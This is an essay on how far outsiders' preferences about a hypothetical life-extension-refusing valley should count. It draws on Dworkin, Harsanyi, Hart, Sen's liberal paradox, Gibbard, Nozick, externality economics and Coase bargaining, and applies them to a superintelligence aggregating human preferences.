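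Ten's version of the objection is harder to answer. Some parents who don't swim would mildly enjoy a theatre themselves, but want a pool for their children much more. Dworkin's rule counts the mild preference and ignores the strong one. Ten concludes that when counting an external preference is unfair, it is unfair because of the preference's content.

The two kinds of preference are also hard to separate. Dworkin discussed a white law student who wants white classmates. The wish concerns the company the student keeps, but it depends on what he thinks of other people. Similarly, a man in the town might say he wants to live in a society where nobody dies of old age. One way to sort out his wish is to ask whether he could satisfy it by moving. He can live in a town where everyone has had the treatment, and that part of his wish is about his own life. If he would still object to the valley from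 there, the rest of his wish is external.

The economist Ng draws the line elsewhere. He would ignore both altruism and malice in social evaluation so far as they don't affect the happiness of the person who has them. That excludes calm disapproval of the valley but keeps the stranger's days of distress, which are just what Mill wanted to exclude. (Utilitarians are not the only ones with this problem: Amartya Sen proved that once people's wishes about each other count, even very small personal rights can clash with something everyone prefers.)

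### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi accepted that some preferences should not count. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) built social utility out of "true preferences", his term for idealized preferences, but excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice even where they survive idealization. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counted the spiteful person as a member of the moral community and excluded only the hostile part of his personality.

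This exclusion depends on the voter's motive, so it only partly protects the valley. If one outsider votes to make life extension compulsory because she envies the valley's peace of mind, and another because he pities people who die early, Harsanyi would exclude her vote and count his. Most people who want to overrule the valley probably do so out of pity, so their votes would still count.

By 1992, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi had gone further and excluded all external preferences from social utility, while allowing that some belong in an individual's own utility. A mother's wish for her children to do well can be part of her own utility, but her wish gives the children's welfare no extra weight in social utility.

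### Devlin's argument and Hart's reply

Lord Devlin's case for enforcing morality avoids all of these exclusions, because he claimed that private vice damages society. In 1957 a British government committee recommended that the law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. Devlin objected in a lecture later reprinted in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He held that shared moral ideas keep a society together as much as its government does, and that a society may suppress vice for the same reason it suppresses treason. If ordinary people, of the kind who sit on juries, feel real disgust at a practice, he took this as a sign that society has reached the limit of what it can tolerate. In his argument, disgust is therefore only evidence of a threat to everyone's interest in living in a society that holds together.

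Hart replied that Devlin had produced no evidence, and that no reputable historian believed private sexual immorality destroys societies. He also accused Devlin of moving from the plausible claim that any society needs some shared morality, including rules against violence and theft, to the implausible claim that a society is identical with its current morality. On that second view, any change in the morality destroys the society. Ten, in the chapter on The Victorian Web, grants that a particular society may need some rules of its own beyond the universal ones, but it is difficult to show that it needs them to survive at all, rather than to survive unchanged. England changed the law in 1967 and went on as a society with a different sexual morality, much as Hart's argument would lead one to expect.

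People may still feel a real loss when the character of their society changes. But without the claim about collapse, they are left with a wish that others keep to the old morality, which is an external preference.

Hart's reply protects the valley, but it also limits what the valley can impose on its own people. Suppose 3,000 of them want life extension. The other 7,000 could say that refusal is what makes the valley a community and that each neighbour who gives in weakens it. They may be right that the valley would change a great deal. But if a change of that kind doesn't entitle the world to force treatment on the valley, it doesn't entitle the 7,000 to keep treatment from the 3,000.

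### What idealization does to wishes about others

Many wishes about other people rest on mistakes. An outsider may want to break up the valley because he believes that its elders lock the gates at night, then lose interest once he learns that anyone can leave. Ten argued that a consistent utilitarian has to count the pain such false beliefs cause for as long as it lasts. Idealized rule does better here because it gives no weight to a wish that the outsider would drop if he knew the facts. Telling him the facts would also end his distress.

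The effect of idealization on hatred is less predictable. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's wish to kill Steve disappears under idealization because Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A man who is proud of his contempt for the valley has no such hope, and better information may not change his contempt. Harsanyi therefore had good reason to exclude malice separately rather than rely on idealization to remove it.

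Compassion may well get stronger with knowledge. Most people care little about distant strangers, partly because they know so little about them. Suppose the stranger who read about the man's death learned exactly what it is like to die of a curable illness, and that some people in the valley refuse treatment because they fear a side effect that doesn't exist. Her horror would probably grow. She has made no mistake and bears no malice, so her wish to intervene would count under Harsanyi's 1977 rule. It might also keep much of its weight under Yudkowsky's scheme, since he wanted a remote idealized self's objections to fade more slowly than its requests.

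The effect could also go the other way. The stranger might come to see why someone would regard eighty years as a complete life. Harsanyi expected sensible people to give very low priority to conditions in remote places, and even lower once well informed. He offered no evidence, and with 800,000 outsiders for each resident, even a very low priority can decide the result. Idealized rule that counts external preferences might therefore be more dangerous to the valley than public opinion is today, when most outsiders hardly think about it. The same goes for wishes about what strangers do with a distant galaxy.

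Outsiders usually feel compassion, though, because someone in the valley is suffering, so it would be odd to dismiss it entirely. A boundary rule can count the suffering and leave out the outsiders' feelings about it. If the person suffering is an adult who has heard about the treatment and refuses it, her own wish decides the matter. If it is a child, the child's interests count in their own right. The number of horrified outsiders makes no difference in either case.

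Mill took a similar view of the Mormons of his day. He strongly disapproved of polygamy and thought it violated the principle of liberty, because it bound women without binding men equally. But he opposed sending an expedition to stamp it out, provided that the Mormons attacked nobody and let anyone who was dissatisfied leave. By the same reasoning, outsiders who are horrified by the valley may insist that people be free to leave it, for the sake of those who want to.

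## Sen's proof that personal rights can clash with unanimous preference

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) started from the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal and proved that a rule that respects unanimous preferences can be illiberal too. Such a rule can threaten a protected zone, which is surprising because when everyone prefers one outcome to another, including the people inside the zone, nobody is left to object.

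### The theorem and its proof

Sen considered methods that take everyone's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for society. He set three conditions:

- Unrestricted preferences: the method has to work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each decide one pair of options, and society ranks that pair as the person who decides it does.

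Society's ranking also can't be circular, because then there might be no best option. Sen proved that no method can meet all of these conditions. Minimal liberalism is a weak requirement compared with a protected zone for the valley, which would give each of 10,000 people control over a great many pairs.

Suppose one dose of the life-extension treatment is left, and only two people could have it: Agnes, who lives in the valley, and her nephew Ben, who lives in the town. Agnes thinks the treatment ruins people. She would like nobody to have it, but she would rather take it herself than see it ruin Ben. Ben wants the treatment, but he would give it up to keep his aunt alive. From best to worst, their rankings are:

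- Agnes: nobody has it, Agnes has it, Ben has it.
- Ben: Agnes has it, Ben has it, nobody has it.

The choice between Agnes having the dose and nobody having it concerns Agnes's body, so she decides it, and society ranks "nobody" above "Agnes". Ben decides between having the dose himself and nobody having it, so society ranks "Ben" above "nobody". Both prefer Agnes having it to Ben having it, so by the Pareto principle society ranks "Agnes" above "Ben". Society therefore ranks "nobody" above "Agnes", "Agnes" above "Ben", and "Ben" above "nobody", so whichever option it picks, another ranks above it.

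Adding more people doesn't change the result if they also prefer Agnes having the dose to Ben having it. The two pairs don't need to share an option either. Suppose Agnes decides between w and x and prefers w, while Ben decides between y and z and prefers y. If Agnes's full ranking, from best to worst, is z, w, x, y and Ben's is x, y, z, w, both prefer x to y and z to w. The social ranking then forms a circle, with w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w.

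Sen's own example involved two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather make Prude read it. Their rankings match Agnes's and Ben's, but Prude and Lewd are easy to dismiss as busybodies, whereas Agnes and Ben are motivated by affection.

### Caring more about someone else's choice than one's own

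As *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out, the two men in Sen's example don't have independent private spheres, because at most one of them can read the book. The single-dose example has the same flaw, so perhaps scarcity causes the conflict. To test this, suppose there are two doses, and each person can accept or refuse one regardless of what the other does. Agnes loses 1 point if she has the treatment and 3 if Ben does. Ben gains 1 point if he has it and 3 if Agnes does.

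| Who has the treatment | Agnes's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Agnes only | −1 | 3 |
| Ben only | −3 | 1 |
| Both | −4 | 4 |

Agnes does better by refusing the treatment whatever Ben does, and Ben does better by accepting it whatever Agnes does. If each decides for themselves, only Ben has the treatment, yet both would be 2 points better off if only Agnes had it. The conflict therefore still occurs without scarcity. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that both like less than another available one.

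With scores like these, the clash arises only when both people care more about the other's choice than about their own. If Ben gained only half a point from Agnes's treatment, he would prefer to have the treatment himself, and they would no longer agree that Agnes should have it instead of him.

### What the theorem means for a system that satisfies preferences

A superintelligence that promised both to satisfy preferences and to respect zones would have to break one of those promises in this case. If it leaves Agnes and Ben alone, it allows an outcome they both like less than another it could bring about. If it gives them the outcome they both prefer, it treats Agnes despite her refusal. Idealizing their preferences first doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem applies to any rankings, including those of wiser people. The right Rovner asked Yudkowsky for, which people would hold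 only over themselves, could therefore conflict with people's extrapolated wishes even if those wishes converged completely.

How often the conflict arises in a world of billions depends on the version of the Pareto principle. If the principle applies only when everyone prefers one outcome to another, the conflict should be rare, since complete agreement is rare. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating an AI system as a function from people's preferences to outcomes, and testing it against conditions from social choice theory. Its version of Pareto rules out an outcome if at least one person prefers a particular alternative and nobody prefers the original outcome to that alternative. Under this version, strangers who don't care about Agnes and Ben can't block their agreement, so the conflict needs only two people.

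*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It concludes that a method of aggregating preferences that satisfies the Pareto principle for all possible preferences can respect the rights of at most one person. This rules out a guarantee for every combination of preferences, but a system could still respect many people's rights when their preferences don't clash.

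One response is to stop aggregating preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should adapt to each individual within universal standards, because no principled aggregation is possible. That works well when people want different things for themselves. But an assistant that served all of Agnes's preferences would try to keep Ben from the treatment, while Ben's assistant would try to get her to accept it.

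### Ignoring wishes about other people

Leaving out external preferences, as Dworkin proposed, removes Sen's conflict. Agnes would rather have the treatment herself than let Ben have it only because of what she wants for Ben. Without that wish she would refuse the treatment, and there would no longer be a unanimous preference.

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, works out how far this goes. His condition, individual sovereignty, covers any two prospects that differ only in what happens to one person, and requires society to rank them as that person does. Prospects include gambles, so society can't impose more caution on someone than he wants for himself. Mori assumes that each person's preferences divide into a part about their own outcome and a part about everyone else's. He proves that society must then rank outcomes by

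$$u_0(x) = \sum_i b_i\, u_{i,i}(x_i),$$

where $u_{i,i}$ is person i's utility from their own outcome $x_i$, and each weight $b_i$ is positive. Wishes about other people can affect the weights and nothing else. In the case with two doses, the sum is highest when Ben has the treatment and Agnes doesn't, whatever their weights are. Mori avoids the impossibility by giving up the Pareto principle, and this is an instance of what that costs.

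Sovereignty covers only choices that affect one person, but the result shows that the formula governs every choice, including those that affect millions. Roughly, this is because society can get from any outcome to any other by changing one person's situation at a time.

Individual sovereignty may have no force where no choice concerns one person alone. If three people must occupy three houses, for example, nobody can move without someone else moving too. The rule applies again if there is a fourth house, because people can move into the vacant one. Similarly, individual sovereignty wouldn't help a superintelligence decide who gets which farm in the valley if every farm had to have exactly one owner and every resident exactly one farm.

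The weights could matter a great deal to the valley. In one version, Mori sets society's trade-off between any two people at the geometric mean of everyone's trade-offs between them, and he warns that society's trade-offs would then reflect people's prejudices. Agnes would still control her own treatment with a low weight, since any positive weight secures that. But if outsiders cared little about the valley, it could get little whenever something had to be shared out.

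Keeping the Pareto principle instead has the opposite effect. Eden and Piacquadio, in *The Ethical Mirror*, find that if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, any social ranking that obeys the Pareto principle must be paternalistic too. This includes a ranking that adds up everyone's full preferences, because it always obeys the principle.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reconciles a liberal condition with a weak form of Pareto by narrowing the rights, so that a person decides between two options only if everyone else is indifferent between them. The two conditions are then consistent, but rights this narrow are a poor basis for a protected zone. Agnes would have no right to refuse the treatment, because Ben cares whether she has it, and the valley's residents could lose their rights because one outsider has strong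 views about the valley.

### Gibbard's result

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that personal rights can conflict with each other even without the Pareto principle. In a version of his example, two brothers, Paul and Max, each choose a white or a blue shirt. Paul wants their shirts to match, and Max wants them to differ. Each has the right to decide the colour of his own shirt, whatever his brother wears.

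Both brothers start in white. Max would rather wear blue, and it is his shirt, so society ranks "Paul white, Max blue" above "both white". Paul would then rather wear blue, so "both blue" ranks higher still. Max would then prefer white, which puts "Paul blue, Max white" above "both blue". Finally, Paul would prefer white, which puts "both white" above "Paul blue, Max white". Every outcome therefore has another ranked above it, even though no step required the brothers to agree.

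Gibbard gives people more rights than Sen does. Gibbard lets Paul decide between any two outcomes that differ only in his own shirt, while Sen would let him decide only a single pair. Still, most people would expect a right to choose one's clothes to include this, and a protected zone would include it too.

Ignoring wishes about other people doesn't clearly help here, because Paul's wish is about his own shirt, even though it depends on his brother's. Mori's theorem excludes such wishes by assumption. Suppose one coin toss puts both brothers in white or both in blue, and another always puts them in opposite colours. Each brother has an even chance of each colour either way, so Mori's assumption requires Paul to be indifferent between the tosses, but he prefers the first. Wishes like Paul's are common. Mori mentions students whose choice of school depends on who else will be there, and many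 people in the valley might want life extension only if their husband or wife had it too.

### Trading rights away

If Agnes and Ben both prefer that she has the treatment and he doesn't, they could agree that she will have it and he will refuse it. Each would gain 2 points compared with choosing separately. Their rights would then allow the outcome they both prefer, because a right to decide normally includes a right to promise how one will decide.

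But both have a reason to cheat. If Ben keeps his word, Agnes scores 0 by refusing the treatment and −1 by having it. If Agnes keeps hers, Ben scores 4 by having the treatment too and 3 by going without. If the treatment is a single injection and Agnes goes first, she can't undo it if Ben then has one as well. If the treatment needs renewing every year, the deal is more likely to last, because Agnes can stop when Ben cheats.

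A superintelligence could enforce the deal perfectly, but it might have to inject Agnes while she protests that she has changed her mind. Mill would not have enforced a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller would be using his freedom to give up all of it. Agnes gives up only one choice, so Mill's reason is weaker here. A reasonable compromise would be to let people trade such rights but withdraw at any time before the treatment, perhaps paying compensation if they do. Some deals that both sides wanted would then fail, but that seems better than forcing treatment on people who are refusing it.

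A shared preference also isn't an agreement. Agnes may prefer the outcome where she has the treatment and Ben doesn't, yet refuse to make a deal for it because she thinks Ben's life isn't hers to bargain over. Even if a superintelligence works out that both would gain, it doesn't have her consent, just as it couldn't infer the town's consent to the smoke.

### Rights as permitted moves

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), rejected the idea that rights should determine how society ranks outcomes. On his view, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and any social ranking then applies only to what remains undecided. Once Agnes has refused the treatment and Ben has accepted it, society has nothing left to decide about either of them.

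Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with the intuitive idea of a right, and they describe rights as game forms instead. A game form lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves, without reference to preferences. Suppose the two brothers dress in the dark, and Paul picks white while Max picks blue. Paul prefers the outcome in which both wear blue, which differs only in his own shirt, so by Sen's definition society has violated his right. But nobody interfered with Paul, who chose freely and guessed wrong.

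This removes Gibbard's problem, since whatever the brothers wear, both have exercised their rights. Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* says the paradox ties liberal society in knots. If rights are permitted moves, the paradox affects only the social ranking, and people can still act. Sen's conflict remains in a milder form, because free choices can still lead Agnes and Ben to a result that both like less than another. For a protected zone, this is probably the best of the ways out, because it specifies what a superintelligence may not prevent people from doing and doesn't require anyone to sort their preferences into kinds.

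It does give a lot of power to whoever designs the game. In the single-dose example, if the superintelligence offers the dose to Agnes first, she takes it because she knows that Ben will take it if she refuses. If Ben gets the first offer, he takes the dose because he knows that Agnes would refuse it. Both are free to accept or refuse on their turn, yet the order of the offers decides who gets the treatment.

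In a related reply in 1992, Sen argued that someone still has to decide which moves to permit, and that this decision needs reasons of its own. Some rights also concern what happens to a person rather than what he does. For example, a game form can express a townsman's right to clean air only by restricting the fires that people in the valley may light. Whether to restrict them depends on whether the smoke counts as harm, which can't be determined from the game form.

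## Harm through prices and harm through direct effects

Whether the valley's smoke counts as harm depends on which effects on others matter, and economists rule out many effects by asking whether they work through market prices. Smoke and noise affect people directly, whatever anyone buys or sells. Economists call such effects technological externalities, even when no technology is involved. A pecuniary externality affects people only through prices. If a newcomer rents a house in the town and pushes up rents, the other tenants are worse off, but she hasn't touched them or anything they own.

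On the standard view, only technological externalities give a government reason to intervene. A boundary rule based on this view could ignore a huge number of effects, including nearly all the ways one person's shopping affects other people.

### How economists came to separate the two

The distinction came out of a dispute about growing industries. In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou argued that markets go wrong when part of the cost or benefit of an activity falls on people who have no say in it. In *Learning from the debate on externalities*, Lagueux recounts one of Pigou's cases, an industry whose growth changes the costs of every firm in it. If brewing expands and hops become more expensive, each brewer suffers from the others' growth. Pigou's critics, including Ellis and Fellner, replied that "rent is not a cost in social resources", meaning that the brewers' extra payments go to the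 hop growers and don't use anything up.

Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, credits Jacob Viner with drawing the distinction in 1931. In 1954 Tibor Scitovsky limited the concept of externality to direct effects within the theory of competitive markets. But for poor countries deciding what to invest in, he kept a wider concept that includes effects through prices. For example, a steelworks can make a railway worth building by lowering the price of steel, and the steelworks' own profits don't reflect that benefit.

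James Buchanan and W. C. Stubblebine argued in 1962 that many direct effects give no reason to change anything either. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem illustrates their point with a gardener whose flowers delight a passer-by. If the passer-by offers her $20 to plant more and she does, both gain. But if she has already planted so much that $20 wouldn't persuade her to plant any more, the payment would only move money from the passer-by to her. Buchanan and Stubblebine called an effect Pareto-relevant only if the people it affects could pay for a change that leaves everyone better off.

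Suppose the smoke costs the town 10 a year, the fires are worth 15 to the valley, and the valley has no other way to keep warm. The town can't offer the valley enough to give up its fires, so the smoke is not Pareto-relevant, and an economist would call the outcome efficient even though the townspeople still cough. Even for direct effects, then, economists ask whether a change could benefit everybody, which is a different question from whether anyone has been harmed.

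### Why a price effect nets out

Suppose the newcomer's arrival raises the rent of ten existing tenants by 1 each. The tenants lose 10 and their landlords gain 10, so the total is unchanged.

Some tenants may also respond to the higher rent, perhaps by giving up a spare room. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain why economists ordinarily ignore this response too. A tenant who gives up a room over a small rent increase was nearly indifferent to keeping it, so he loses almost nothing.

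A large rent increase can force someone out of a home he values and still raise the total benefit to everyone involved. Say a tenant values his house at 30 a year and pays 20. Newcomers push the rent to 50, he leaves, and someone who values the house at 60 moves in. The first tenant loses 10, the difference between the house's value to him and his old rent. The landlord gains 30 and the new tenant gains 10, so the total rises by 30.

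If the smoke costs the town 10, by contrast, nobody receives that 10. People in the valley benefit from their fires, but they would be just as warm if the wind blew the other way. That change would save the town 10 at nobody's expense, whereas cancelling the rent rise would cost the landlords the 10 it saved the tenants.

### Mill on fair competition

Mill reached a similar conclusion about competition in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*. He wrote that a person pursuing a legitimate aim often causes others pain or loss, or takes something they had reasonable hopes of getting. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thought the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared such losses, and that society should interfere only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

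Mill regarded trade as a social act, which society may regulate, and not as something that concerns only the competitors. He defended free competition because it is "better for the general interest of mankind". He therefore protected conduct that harms others through prices less strongly than self-regarding conduct. If competition stopped serving the general interest in some area of life, his reason for allowing the losses would no longer apply there. He also remarked that such conflicts of interest often arise from bad social institutions, although some would remain under any institutions.

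### When price changes affect the total

Price effects net out only under certain assumptions, which Greenwald and Stiglitz spell out. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, and all profits must go to people within the economy. There must also be a market for everything that matters, including insurance against every risk, and people must know what they are buying. No real economy meets the last two conditions. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that without them, a government can almost always find taxes and subsidies that make everyone better off, even if it can't supply the missing insurance or information.

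Their argument about missing insurance can be told with farmers who sell grain to merchants:

1. The farmers can't insure against a bad harvest. An extra pound in a bad year is therefore worth much more to them than an extra pound in a good year, while merchants value both about equally.
2. The price of grain in a bad year determines how much money passes from merchants to farmers, so it does some of the work that insurance would have done.
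3. That price depends partly on how much grain people have stored. Each person's store has a tiny effect on it, so everyone ignores the effect when deciding how much to store.
4. Together these decisions do move the price. The farmers gain as many pounds as the merchants lose, or the reverse, but a pound is not worth the same to both.
5. A small tax or subsidy on storage can therefore shift prices so that both groups expect to do better.

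Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and a farmer values a pound three times as much in a bad year. A policy changes prices so that farmers receive 10 pounds more in bad years and 11 pounds less in good ones. Over one year of each kind, merchants gain 1 pound. Farmers lose 11 pounds in the good year, but the 10 they gain in the bad year are worth 30 good-year pounds to them, so they come out 19 ahead.

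For a single good, the effect on welfare of a small tax $t$ that works through future prices is

$$-\sum_k b_k \frac{ds_k}{dt} \sum_h m_{hk}\, x_{hk}.$$

Here $b_k$ is the probability of situation $k$, such as a bad harvest, and $ds_k/dt$ is how much the tax changes the good's price in that situation. Household $h$ buys a net amount $x_{hk}$, which is negative if it sells, and $m_{hk}$ is what an extra pound would be worth to it then, compared with a pound now. Purchases and sales balance, so the $x_{hk}$ add up to zero across households. If everyone is fully insured, $m_{hk}$ is the same for every household, so the inner sum is zero and the gains and losses from the price change cancel as usual. Without full insurance, the inner sum is usually not zero.

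Missing information has a similar effect. When firms cannot tell good workers from bad, a change in wages alters who joins the hiring pool, and so changes the average quality of workers for every firm. No matching gain or loss cancels this out.

The problem remains even in a large economy. If a purchase raises a price by a thousandth of a penny and a million people each buy one unit, together they pay £10 more.

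These effects may be small. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) gives an example with two groups, each producing one good that everyone wants. Two states of the world are equally likely, and each group is more productive in a different one. Nobody can buy insurance, so people shift effort towards the state in which they would be poor. If they all shifted slightly less, everyone's expected utility, a score for how well off they are, would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106, or about 0.1%. In a second example people take too much risk rather than too little, so a government would need detailed knowledge even to push in the right direction.

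The failure of price effects to net out therefore gives the valley's case some support, but perhaps not much. Lee and Zeckhauser observe that nobody can insure their earning ability, and the valley's grandparents could not have insured against advanced AI making farmland too expensive. If they could have, their descendants might now collect enough to stay. But small taxes that benefit everyone might do little for a community about to lose its land.

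A superintelligence could break the other assumptions too. If one system runs most of the economy, it doesn't take prices as given, because its own decisions set them. It might even raise the price of salt to pressure people in the valley into accepting its advice. This would be a use of power over them against their will, even though it worked through a price. And if machines owned by nobody collected the higher rents, the tenants' loss of 10 might have no matching gain to any person.

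### The same loss with and without a market

Lagueux argues that economists define externalities only as whatever they think the market leaves out. This makes the line between price effects and direct effects depend on property law. Suppose a factory upstream uses so much of a river that the valley's fields dry out. If nobody owns the water, the effect is direct and counts as a technological externality. If the law divides the water into tradable shares and the factory outbids the farmers for them, the fields still dry out, but the effect comes through prices and counts as a pecuniary externality.

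The market changes who gets paid. If the farmers own the original shares, they can refuse to sell, or sell and live on the proceeds. If the government auctions the shares and spends the money in the capital, the farmers lose their water and receive nothing. A rule that ignored every price effect would let someone invalidate the valley's complaint by creating a market and giving the first shares to people other than the farmers.

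### Totals and status

Even where gains and losses cancel in the total, they fall on different people. A tenant who pays 1 more is poorer, though his landlord is richer by the same amount. The money total also measures what people will pay, which depends on what they have. A rich man may offer 60 for a cottage he will visit twice a year, while the family living there can offer only 30. Transferring the cottage to him raises the total but may well lower happiness.

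Status goods cause a different difficulty. A status good, such as the grandest house in the street, is worth having partly because other people have less of it. If two neighbours each spend 10 trying to have the grander house and end up level, as they began, they have wasted 20 between them. Each is harmed directly by what the other has built, not through prices. Lagueux notes that Pigou, following the economist Thorstein Veblen, included such effects in his list of costs that fall on others.

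If every direct effect counted as harm, someone in the valley who felt inferior because townspeople live to 300 would have a complaint against them. That feeling is close to envy, which Harsanyi excluded, and a boundary rule should exclude it too. But falling behind can also deprive people of opportunities. Suppose a young woman from the valley wants to be a doctor, and the town's medical school admits the 50 applicants with the best marks. Once the other applicants use AI to improve their memories, she can't get in, although she knows as much as the doctors of her mother's day. Mill's remark about competitive examinations suggests that she has no complaint. A reasonable response would be to let her qualify to treat people in the valley by meeting a fixed standard, since her patients need a competent doctor, whatever her rank among the applicants.

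### Pricing the valley out

Suppose advanced AI runs the economy outside the valley and makes outsiders much richer. Firms and households there bid more for land, energy and materials until people in the valley can't afford to live as they do, even though nobody has trespassed or threatened anyone.

How quickly this could happen depends mostly on land, because nobody can make much more of it. A household in the valley might earn 100 a year and spend 20 on rent. If the supply of land is fixed and outsiders keep spending the same share of their growing incomes on it, rents rise in step with those incomes. Once outside incomes have grown fivefold, rent takes everything the household earns. This takes about 54 years if outside incomes grow 3% a year, and about six if they grow 30%. If machines also undercut the valley's cheese and the household's income falls to 50, rent only has to reach two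 and a half times its original level, which takes less than four years at 30% growth.

These sums could easily overstate the danger. Machines that grow food indoors would free farmland, and richer people might not want land in proportion to their wealth. Energy and materials are less fixed than land, so AI could make them cheaper if supply grows faster than demand. But cheap goods would help the household only if it wanted them, and a community that lives by farming would still need land.

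If the valley's households own their farms, higher land prices make them richer, and the danger comes from taxes and the growing temptation to sell. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that AI agents could negotiate with developers on residents' behalf. He suggests taxing residents on the price they claim, to discourage them from naming absurd prices to block a project. Under a 2% tax, a family that wouldn't sell its farm for less than £5 million would owe £100,000 a year. The tax would then fall hardest on people who sincerely don't want to leave.

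One reason to deny that being priced out is a harm is that nobody has a right to a particular price. On Feinberg's account, a household that is priced out has suffered a loss but has not been wronged. The number of bidders also makes it hard to say who did the harm. Each bid for land has an effect too small and widely spread to breach a duty to anyone in particular, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes one person's failure to contribute to a public good.

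The best reason, though, is that counting price effects as harms would leave almost no choices inside a protected zone. The man who refuses life extension costs the clinic a sale. The valley keeps land off the market, which raises rents elsewhere. If price effects were harms, outsiders, who far outnumber the valley's residents, could cite those rents as grounds for breaking it up.

However, high rents can drive the farmers out of the valley as completely as a flood could. Mill's defence of competition appealed to the general interest, and it is most convincing when the losers can try something else. A failed candidate can sit another examination or choose another profession. The farmers could only move to cheaper land, if any remained, or give up farming and live like everybody else. They may also be in a weak position because land and wealth were already unfairly divided, in which case the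 outsiders are outbidding them with money that should partly have belonged to the farmers.

Separating complaints about particular purchases from complaints about the whole economy can reconcile these arguments. The valley shouldn't be able to veto a purchase because it raises a price, and outsiders shouldn't be able to veto the valley's refusal to sell. But the valley may have a claim on the rules that determine who owns what and who pays tax. This leaves the zone intact, and nobody has to trace the harm to a particular bidder.

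### No remedy, guaranteed holdings or income support

If being priced out is neither a harm nor an injustice, no one owes the valley a remedy. The valley then lasts only as long as its people can pay, and the only help they can expect is charity.

If they do have a claim, one way to meet it is to guarantee holdings, meaning fixed amounts of land, water and fuel that they keep however much prices rise. This protects the way of life directly, but outsiders give up whatever else they could have done with the land, and they give up more as they get richer. The guarantee would have to exempt the land from taxes based on its market value, or the valley could still lose it. It should also let individual residents leave with something of value, because a farmer who can't sell or exchange his share may be too poor to go.

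The other way is income support, which lets people decide for themselves whether to stay. It can fail badly if the government adjusts payments for average prices. Suppose land becomes five times as expensive while everything else halves in price:

| Household | Spending on land | Spending on everything else | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, before | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Town, after | 50 | 45 | 95 |
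| Valley, before | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Valley, after | 100 | 40 | 140 |

If the government set payments by the town's cost of living, it would cut the valley's payments by 5% just as the valley's costs rose by 40%. Payments would have to follow the price of what people in the valley use.

Financial support for 10,000 people would hardly affect the price of land. If billions of people received it and many wanted small farms, they would bid against one another for land, and much of the money would end up with landowners. Guaranteeing people land instead of money would avoid that problem, but there may not be enough land to give a farm to every household that wants one.

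## Bargaining over spillovers when deals cost almost nothing

Under the boundary rule, the people a spillover reaches may make a deal with the chooser before any wider body intervenes. Transaction costs often prevent this, because finding everyone downwind of a fire, agreeing on terms and enforcing them can cost more than the deal is worth. If AI made these costs negligible, people could settle many more spillovers by bargaining.

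### The valley's filter

Suppose the valley's wood fires are worth 100 a year to its people, the smoke costs the town 80 a year, and a filter costing 30 a year would stop the smoke. Together, the two communities gain 20 a year from unfiltered fires, 70 from filtered fires, and nothing without fires.

If the town has a right to clean air, the valley can put out its fires, pay the town at least 80 to put up with the smoke, or buy a filter for 30. It buys the filter. If the valley has a right to burn, the town would pay up to 80 to stop the smoke and the valley would fit the filter for anything above 30, so they might settle on 55.

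| Who has the right | What happens | Valley | Town | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Valley buys the filter | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Valley | No deal | 100 | −80 | 20 |
| Valley | Town pays 55 for the filter | 125 | −55 | 70 |

The filter gets fitted whoever has the right, and the law determines only who pays. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes this argument with a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping it. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more.

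Coase also thought that both sides cause this kind of harm. In an English case of the 1870s, a man's chimneys began to smoke into his rooms after his neighbours built a higher wall and stacked timber on their roof. A jury awarded him £40, but the appeal court overturned the award, and one judge said that the man had caused the nuisance himself by lighting a fire. Coase argued that the wall and the fire caused it together, since removing either would have ended it.

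This helps find the cheapest remedy. If the town could keep the smoke out by sealing its windows for 20, that would be better than a filter. But finding the cheapest remedy doesn't settle who should have the right. A burglary also requires someone who owns something worth stealing, and nobody concludes that the owner should pay the burglar to stay away.

The economist George Stigler named Coase's result the Coase theorem. Coase said he had hoped to persuade economists to leave the world of zero transaction costs. When bargaining costs too much, the law affects what happens. If the valley is liable and can't strike a deal with the town, it buys the filter for 30. If the valley isn't liable, the town seals its windows for 20, which is 10 cheaper. If the two costs were reversed, making the valley liable would be cheaper, so Coase thought the best rule depends on the facts of each case.

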